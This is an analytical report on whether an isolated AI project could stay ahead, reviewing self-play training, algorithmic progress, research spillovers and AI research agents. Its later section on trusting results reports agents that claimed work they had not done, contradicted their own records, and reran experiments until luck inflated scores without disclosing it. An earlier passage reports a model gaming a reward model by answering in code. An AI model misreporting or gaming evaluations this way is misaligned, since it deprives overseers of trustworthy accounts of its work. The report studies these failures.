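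This result depended on people, who wrote Lean, the large library of definitions and theorems that Lean proofs usually build on, and the text the model had learned from before it began. They also supplied the target problems that kept its practice useful. A sealed project could copy the language, the library and a long list of open problems before it closed, and the checker would work just as well inside. Its rivals would have the same checker, though, so automatic checking reduces the disadvantage of being sealed off without giving the project a lead.

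Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask how long such a process can continue. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially even when the conjecturer moves through it at random. This is encouraging, but a system with few ideas could also produce an exponentially growing list of true but pointless theorems. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity and a conjecturer designed to increase it.

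### Tasks without a verifier

For most of what people ask of a language model, no program can decide whether the answer is good. The usual substitute is a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, had it write its own instructions, and used a reward model to score its answers.

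Against that original model, the self-play version won 40.6% of comparisons, and a version trained by RL on existing instructions won 40.9%. The original would win a third of comparisons against itself and tie another third. Self-play did about as well as training on existing instructions, but neither method gained much. Applying self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1%, but the model got worse on a set of typical chatbot questions.

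In earlier runs with one reward model, the Solver learned to score well by answering most questions in Python, whether or not the user wanted code. Other runs ended in nonsense. Kuba and colleagues prevented this by having the original model also rate each exchange for clarity and helpfulness, but they note that the judge's quality still limits how far the Solver can improve.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tries to raise that limit by training the judge along with the Challenger and the Solver. A judge that learned from its own verdicts would only become more confident in its biases, so J-Zero trains it on pairs of answers where how each was produced suggests which is better. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer the models assembled from smaller subtasks should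 be better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

The researchers checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. Claude preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 88% of cases at first and about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21% of comparisons in the first iteration, so most of those early labels were wrong. Once the Solver had improved, the assembled answer won 70% to 80%.

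J-Zero was still improving after ten iterations, whereas R-Zero peaked at the second in the same experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter Solver, J-Zero's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a fixed judge, J-Zero stopped improving after about three iterations.

This is the best sign so far that self-play can work without a verifier. However, the judge began as a ready-made reward model, so it brought in preferences from outside the loop. Language models also graded the open-ended tests, and part of the gain on those tests may come from learning to produce answers that language models rate highly. A sealed project would want to check its judge against human judgments from time to time, but only its own staff could provide them.

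### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even when RL clearly raises a model's scores, researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that RL had made good solutions more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve. It compared models before and after RL by letting them try each problem many times. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. The original models could also already produce the trained models' solutions.

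For example, suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes a model much more reliable on the first but causes it to stop using the rare approach that solves the second.

| | Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

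The trained model is far more useful to someone who needs an answer now, but the original model is better for a project with a verifier and plenty of computing power, because it eventually solves both problems.

If RL could do no more than this, a sealed project's models could get better at using what they had learned from people but could not go beyond it. The study found that distillation from a stronger model adds new ways of reasoning, but a project in the lead has no stronger model to learn from.

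The finding may not be that general, though, because a model given many attempts can reach some correct answers by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition often used to test AI, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times per problem would get about 23% of them right. Luck raises the original models' scores more, because their answers vary more, but this objection doesn't apply to proofs or to well-tested code.

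AlphaGo Zero also shows that RL can create new abilities, since its network began by playing at random. Language models have difficulty getting started on problems they never solve. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, 128 attempts will almost certainly produce no success and so nothing to learn from. But if practice on easier, related problems raises its success rate to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 72%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a similar curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

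The two positions are compatible if the outcome depends on how the project chooses its problems. RL on a fixed set mostly improves what a model can nearly do already, while a well-chosen sequence of problems can keep extending what it can do. Self-play is meant to generate such a sequence automatically, so the tendency of problem-setters to produce repetitive or needlessly complicated problems is a serious weakness.

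### Starting without human data

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no human text at the start of training. They began with two random neural networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner predicts each next byte (a number from 0 to 255) of the programs' output. Because computers store text, pictures and sound as bytes, the researchers could then test the learner on real data it had never seen.

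The hard part was deciding which programs to reward. Rewarding output that is hard to predict would fail, because the generator could simply add random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward output that builds on what the learner has recently been able to learn. For each program they calculate

reward = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

where g is the direction in which the program's output would change the learner's parameters, θ_now is the current parameters, θ_past is the parameters halfway through the training so far, and P adjusts for the size of the steps that training takes. Output that the learner has mastered gives a g close to zero. Random output gives a g unrelated to the learner's progress. Both earn little.

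The generator soon produced programs that output recognisable mathematics, such as the Fibonacci sequence, which it reached within 512 rounds. Random sampling would probably have needed more than 53,000. The learner could also infer simple rules from examples, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers.

Predictions of real text, images, music and speech improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power, C, following the curve

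loss = E + A × C^(−α)

For text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in published studies of ordinary pretraining. Halving the distance to the limit E takes about 280 times as much computing power at 0.123 and about 1,100 times as much at 0.099. Self-play's curve should still level off at a higher loss, so the higher α doesn't mean that self-play would overtake ordinary pretraining.

The learner still predicted text far worse than an ordinary language model. With a million parameters, it needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of web text, while large language models trained on human text need less than one. Guessing evenly among all 256 bytes takes 8 bits, and guessing evenly among 40 characters takes about 5.3. All the models in the experiment had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose training settings, though not to train the models.

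They explain the result by dividing what a model learns into universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, and contingent information, which is true only of a particular world. Computation can supply universal structure without limit, but no amount of it will reveal the capital of France. In their formula,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information and D_u is the amount of universal structure. (α and C have different meanings here than in the previous formula.) Self-play increases only D_u, so the term with D_c does not change.

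A sealed project would already have some data, and this method might help it get more from that data. When the researchers continued training a 24-million-parameter learner on real data after self-play, it needed 28% fewer image tokens and 35% fewer audio tokens than a model starting from random parameters. It also learned faster from text, but the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. These comparisons don't count the computing power used for self-play, so the method would suit a project limited more by data than by computing power, if the benefit holds in models thousands of times larger.

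### Facts that only observation supplies

Contingent information still matters after pretraining. Self-play, like rewriting, can work out what follows from a project's archive but can't add new observations of the outside world. Kuba and colleagues accept that human knowledge of the physical world limits self-play, and expect that limit to change only when AI systems can collect their own evidence.

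An AI may absorb existing knowledge very quickly, but it often has to wait for new evidence until the process it is studying has run its course. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself because a simulated game of Go is a real game, whereas a trial that follows patients for a year takes a year, however quickly an AI analyses the results. This weakens Yudkowsky's reply to the objection that Go is a closed system.

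Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a more general version of this argument, which he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is so much larger and more complicated than any agent in it that no agent can learn everything it needs in advance. An agent has to keep learning as it goes, including from the particular people and situations it deals with. This counts against relying on a fixed archive of human text, and also against relying on simulation, since any world that fits inside a project's computers is much smaller than the real one.

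David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero research, is more optimistic. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that discover knowledge through their own experience instead of learning it from human data. In a 2025 essay, he and Sutton argued that experience should become the main source of learning. A sealed project could produce all of that experience on its own computers if simulations are enough. Otherwise, it would need its own laboratories and robots, and it still couldn't learn how the public responds to its products without ending its isolation.

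## How much does a leading lab depend on research done elsewhere?

A leading lab depends heavily on outside research over several years, but probably not much over a few months. Most of the measured savings in training come from a few big ideas, which tend to start in one organisation and spread to the rest. A lab that isolates itself for three months will probably miss none of them. The longer it stays isolated, the more likely it is to miss one, and it also has to run experiments whose results it could have read.

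### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. To the extent that AI improves this way, a sealed project has to find those methods itself. If AI improved only because developers bought more chips, the project could keep up by buying chips too.

Better algorithms also produced gains before language models existed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a comparison of about 20 years of programs that solve logic problems. New programs on old computers solved roughly as many problems as old programs on new computers, so better algorithms had helped about as much as better hardware.

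For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate assumes that

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

where k measures how much a model gains from extra computation and b measures the quality of the training method. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share a method and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

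yearly saving = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly saving, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

In the same data, leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so better methods account for a little over half of the improvement. "Methods" here covers everything except the amount of computation, including better training data. A project that never increased its computation would still have gained about 7 of the 13 ECI points a year.

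Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives methods even more credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those models advanced the frontier.

Reinforcement learning explains part of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index (137 against 149). The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps are unreliable. The figures also don't show which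 methods each company invented and which it learned from others.

### A few big ideas or many small ones

A sealed project falls behind a little every month if progress comes from thousands of small ideas. If progress comes from a few big ideas instead, the project loses almost no ground in most months, but a lot when one is discovered elsewhere.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They built a small modern language model, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score.

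Most improvements saved less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total factor of 21.7 compared with an older design, but the measured factor was 7.9.

The researchers found the missing gains by training models of several sizes. The LSTM, an older design, reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach a modest score, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amount of computation developers used in 2023.

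| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because savings multiply. The second row refers to a correction that DeepMind published in 2022. Developers had been following a rule from OpenAI that favoured very large models, and DeepMind showed that they should increase data and model size in equal proportion. The 20-tokens-per-parameter rule of thumb comes from that work.

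These changes leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even if small ideas produced all of it, they would account for only about 28% of the 22,000-fold gain, and the two big ideas for the other 72%.

That conclusion rests on a long extrapolation, though, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test changes to training data, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that such changes have saved more computation than new recipes since 2019. Better data usually comes from many separate decisions about what to keep. Some small ideas save no operations but keep a large training run from failing, or make it run faster on real chips. So Hanson's point that a big idea needs many small ones still holds, even if the small ones contribute little to the measured saving.

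The study ends in 2023, just before reasoning models appeared. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models helped about as much as using ten times the pretraining computation. If the switch counts as a third big idea, the field has had one about every three years since 2017.

A sealed project's risk then depends on how long it stays sealed. Suppose the project would find 30% of the big ideas itself, like the leader in the earlier model. The chance that outsiders find at least one big idea first in t years is

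1 − e^(−0.7 × t/3)

This comes to about 6% for three months, 21% for one year and 50% for three years. The project might find the idea later, but the delay could still eliminate a lead of several months. At a sixfold saving a year, a tenfold saving equals about 15 months of progress, and the transformer's 352-fold saving equals more than three years.

Scale adds another difficulty for a project that can't afford more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding, illustrates an extreme case with the formula

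capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. With A at 10 and T at 5, capability is 25. Doubling A changes nothing, but doubling T raises capability to 100. In such a world, a project with a fixed number of chips would soon get no benefit from new ideas, whoever found them.

But researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that companies probably measure their progress every few months. Their computing power grows only modestly in that time, so most of the progress they measure should not depend on that growth. This is a guess about private measurements, and Davidson asks the companies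 to publish them.

### Which way ideas have flowed

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but they built it partly from outside ideas. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words, came from a 2014 paper by academic researchers working with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The residual connections that make deep networks trainable came from Microsoft. OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model in 2018. If OpenAI had cut itself off from outside research at the start of 2017, it would have had to invent the design on its own.

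Reasoning models spread in the opposite direction, from a leading lab to its rivals. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and others followed within months. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but its rivals knew that such a model was possible and could study how it behaved. DeepSeek then published its own method, so OpenAI could read it too.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a lot of computing power have produced many of the most notable ideas, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models. It also names two important ideas from DeepSeek, which had far less computing power. One of them, multi-head latent attention, saves memory on long texts by compressing the numbers a model normally stores for every earlier word as it writes. Moonshot later used this method in Kimi K2.

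DeepSeek's other idea, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), simplifies reinforcement learning. An earlier method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to predict how well each attempt should go. GRPO does without that network. It has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the scores:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

DeepSeek developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that takes less compute than PPO, the OpenAI method it was based on. Alibaba then used GRPO to train Qwen3, so it benefited from research done at two other companies.

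These histories suggest that a leading lab contributes more big ideas than a typical rival, but that most of the big ideas it uses still come from elsewhere. Neither Google in 2017 nor OpenAI in 2024 was the only source of good ideas. A large lab is also well placed to use outside work, because ideas that pay off at scale can look unimpressive in small experiments. A university group might publish an idea that it can't test at scale, and a one-way closed lab with enough chips could test it and keep the result secret.

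### What it costs to rediscover an idea

Most research computing goes to finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research computing with their spending on the final training runs of the models they released. Most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, and models they never released.

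| Company and period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Other research spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

A company that knew exactly which methods to use could in principle avoid most of the spending on research computing. With OpenAI's methods, a follower might have reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing. An isolated project, by contrast, would have to repeat outsiders' experiments without knowing how they turned out.

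Suppose outsiders test 20 promising methods and publish the one that works. A reader can check the published method with one experiment. A sealed project that tries the same 20 in random order would need an average of 10.5 experiments to find it. It also wouldn't know that any of them worked, so it might give up too early.

In practice followers save much less than this. MiniMax and Z.ai were behind the frontier and could learn from it, yet they spent several times as much on other research as on final runs. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs seems to fit the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but it depends heavily on one video model. Without it, the share falls to about 12%, though this is probably an underestimate. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because they have data on only three companies, with wide error margins for each. Published methods evidently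 still take a lot of work to apply, so a sealed project would lose less than the full cost of the outside research.

Replacing outside research also takes people as well as chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In the earlier model, a sealed leader gained 6 ideas a month instead of 16. To produce all 16 itself, it would need about 2.7 times as much of both labour and computing power. If its computing power stayed the same, it would need six times as much labour, which probably only AI systems working as researchers could supply.

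Such increases would be very expensive. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and most of that already went to research, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

### Would all the labs' secrets together beat the leader?

Outside research also includes work that other labs keep private. *A small observation about the AI arms race* suggests that if labs stop publishing and protect their secrets well, each may end up with different ideas. Together they could then train a much better model than any of them could alone. The post calls this "sort of plausible" and offers no data.

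How much pooling would help depends on how many of its rivals' secrets the leader already has. Suppose there are ten secret methods, each of which cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.5. The leader has six of them, and its rivals have all ten between them. If the savings multiplied fully, the four extra methods would make the pooled project about five times as efficient as the leader. If the savings overlapped as much as those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, it would be about three times as efficient, which is worth seven months of progress at the sixfold rate. With the same overlap in savings, pooling would be worth less than four months if the leader already had eight of the ten methods.

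Labs seem to believe that their secrets would help their rivals. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic has a commercial reason to be cautious, so the removal shows that it considers the secrets valuable but doesn't establish how valuable they are.

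Some evidence also suggests that labs can differ for a long time in how well they use a major method. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic mastered later.

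Help from AI coding tools could also explain Anthropic's acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, a leading company with access to everything its rivals published still took about a year longer to get the full benefit of a known idea. Pooling would then be worth more than the secret ideas alone, because participants would also share the skill of making them work. But a pool that excluded the leader would be the kind of coalition Kokotajlo thought would be hard to organise.

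### Scientists cut off after 1914

The split between scientists during and after the First World War is a fairly close parallel to a sealed project. When the war began, scientists in the Allied countries and in Germany and its allies lost much of their access to each other's work. Allied scientists then kept their former enemies out of international conferences and associations for several years after the war.

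Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the value of foreign research by studying this break. They used prewar citations to identify scientists who relied on top research from abroad and scientists who relied on top research from their own side, then compared how the two groups' output changed. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison removes much of the war's general effect on science.

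After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals than the comparison would predict. They also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The drop in output depended on the quality of the missing research, and was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. In absolute terms, output fell most among the most productive scientists.

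This fits the evidence that a few big ideas account for most of the gains in AI. A sealed project could miss thousands of ordinary papers with little harm, but its best researchers might be set back a lot without a few outstanding ones. The study is somewhat reassuring for a leader, because scientists whose own side did the best work in their field had less to lose from being cut off. The damage to a sealed project would therefore depend on how much of the field's best work it does itself.

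Unlike those scientists, a modern lab has hundreds of researchers and the computing power to test its own ideas, which should reduce the loss. But during the war, scientists kept the older literature and could still learn something through neutral countries, whereas a fully sealed project would receive nothing new.

### How much companies gain from each other's research

Companies are usually much less closed off from each other. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, studied American companies from 1981 to 2001. A competitor's research can give a company ideas, but it can also draw away its customers. To separate the two effects, the economists measured how similar companies were in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the products they sold. They also used changes in tax credits, which alter research spending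 for reasons that have little to do with new scientific opportunities.

"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (2013) estimated that research returned about 55% to the economy and 21% to the company that paid for it, so well over half of the benefit went to others. An isolated project could lose especially large benefits from outside research in AI, because companies learn most from others that use similar technology, and the leading labs all build transformers.

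The numbers themselves may not apply to AI labs. They are averages across many industries. Also, a company that patents an invention has to publish it, whereas AI companies mostly rely on secrecy, so research spillovers between today's labs could be smaller.

### Secret cryptography

Intelligence agencies are the best historical example of a one-way closed project. Britain's GCHQ and America's National Security Agency (NSA) kept their work on codes secret while reading what outsiders published, and in some areas they were years ahead.

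In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could, in principle, exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT invented essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ was six years ahead on the idea and four on the method, and it kept its work secret until 1997.

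Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by studying how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. IBM's researchers discovered it in the 1970s while designing a standard cipher, and the NSA, which already knew about it, asked IBM to keep it secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the attack in 1990, about 16 years after IBM found it.

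These leads are far longer than the few months that separate AI companies today. But very few people outside the agencies worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, so the agencies had little outside research to compete with, whereas AI is now an enormous field. They also had government money and did not need to sell anything. And the examples are probably unusual, since people rarely tell stories about the many secrets that outsiders matched within months.

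The agencies' success also depended on knowledge from outside. Ellis said a wartime report from the American telephone company Bell gave him the idea that people might be able to communicate securely without sharing a key. Cocks had studied number theory at university and used it to find a way to do this. GCHQ made little practical use of the discovery, partly because computers were too slow. Outside researchers developed it into digital signatures and secure internet connections.

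## Can a project's own AI researchers replace outside researchers?

A project's own AI researchers can't yet replace outside researchers. By late 2026 the best models chose experiments more efficiently than human experts when a clear score showed whether each experiment had worked, but they did badly when asked to invent a training method or answer an open question. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic by less than a factor of two, and in the simple model above, a sealed project needs a larger speedup than that just to hold its lead. These abilities are improving quickly, so a project that sealed itself off in a year or two might have a much better substitute for outsiders than one that did so today.

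### What outsiders contribute

Outside researchers supply labour and also ideas that the project's own staff would not have had. Because they disagree about which problems matter, they try many approaches at once. They also check one another's work, which saves readers from building on results that nobody else could reproduce. In a first attempt to list the tasks that make up AI research, Epoch AI named over sixty in six categories. Any single test of AI researchers covers only a few of them.

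### Choosing experiments

The most favourable results come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests experimental taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight AI research tasks. They keep the tasks secret but describe a similar one, in which the model chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on the chosen text predicts good writing in all nine languages.

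To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn let each model only describe its experiments. A second model, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The comparison is

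compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours, to reach the same score

A model that matches an expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

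The models' final scores, ignoring chip time, have improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up. So recent models mostly reach a good result sooner rather than reaching a much better one. That would save a sealed project a lot of computing power but give it few results that its rivals lack.

The models also did much worse without a clear score to aim for, which frontier research rarely provides. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models had to build their own measures of progress, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score, and four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

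Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive than models. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little to do more than adapt and combine known methods.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. The researchers picked a recent paper that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. It introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They then asked the two models to invent their own technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

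On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but only 15% at equal training times, because it slowed training down. It also appears to be copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither model fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. This also matters for a one-way closed project, whose AI researchers may struggle to use outside research even though they can read it.

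Agents have also failed at open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results and rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

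The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes. Both results were clear-cut, but they come from only two papers, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's answer to a question they had answered themselves.

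AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review, which is a less demanding test. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a manuscript that passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions.

These failures don't show that models lack new ideas in general. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) points out that models have been solving very hard open problems in mathematics. A model can check a proof as soon as it has written it, but may need weeks of chip time to find out whether a training method works. Developers have also released stronger models since both tests.

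### Deciding what to work on

Models seem weaker at choosing questions than at answering them. Hall and Myers tested this in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. This kind of judgement is hard to measure because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences within each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimates that other researchers would share those preferences only 77% of the time.

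*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This suggests that a sealed project's models could work out only the outline of what outsiders were discovering. The comparison is a poor test of originality, because a proposal may be good even if nobody publishes anything like it.

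### Knowing which results to believe

A project that relied on AI researchers would also need to know when they were wrong. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to existing papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

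The agents in Epoch AI's test misled their readers too. Both repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats.

Other models can catch some of these faults. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search every run for cheating, then confirmed by hand whatever it flagged. A sealed project could probably automate much of this checking, but it would also have to make its AI researchers act on the criticism.

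### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside estimate of AI's effect on research at a leading lab, even though Anthropic removed some of the evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

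Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

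The research multiplier is lower than 1.9, because AI caused only part of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been

1 + 20% × 0.9 = 1.18

and the multiplier is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. METR's overall range for the acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports, which gives multipliers from 1.2 to 2.1. All of these leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so they may be somewhat low.

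Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In a public report in August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low.

In the simple model, a sealed leader gains ideas faster than its rival only if its multiplier is above 2.33 when the rival has no AI help, or above 5 when the rival has the same multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.6, the leader would gain 9.6 ideas a month. A rival without AI help would gain 14 a month and erase a 48-idea lead in about 11 months. A rival with the same multiplier would gain 16.4 a month and erase the lead in about seven months, only a month later than if neither had AI help.

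Even 1.6 may be too high for a sealed project, because METR measured it at a company that can read outside research. The models in TasteVal could also search the internet. METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people, according to Globaia, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

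METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI, and some forecasters expect this loop to keep speeding up progress even with a fixed number of chips. Whether the loop can do so depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a project gets from a given set of chips.

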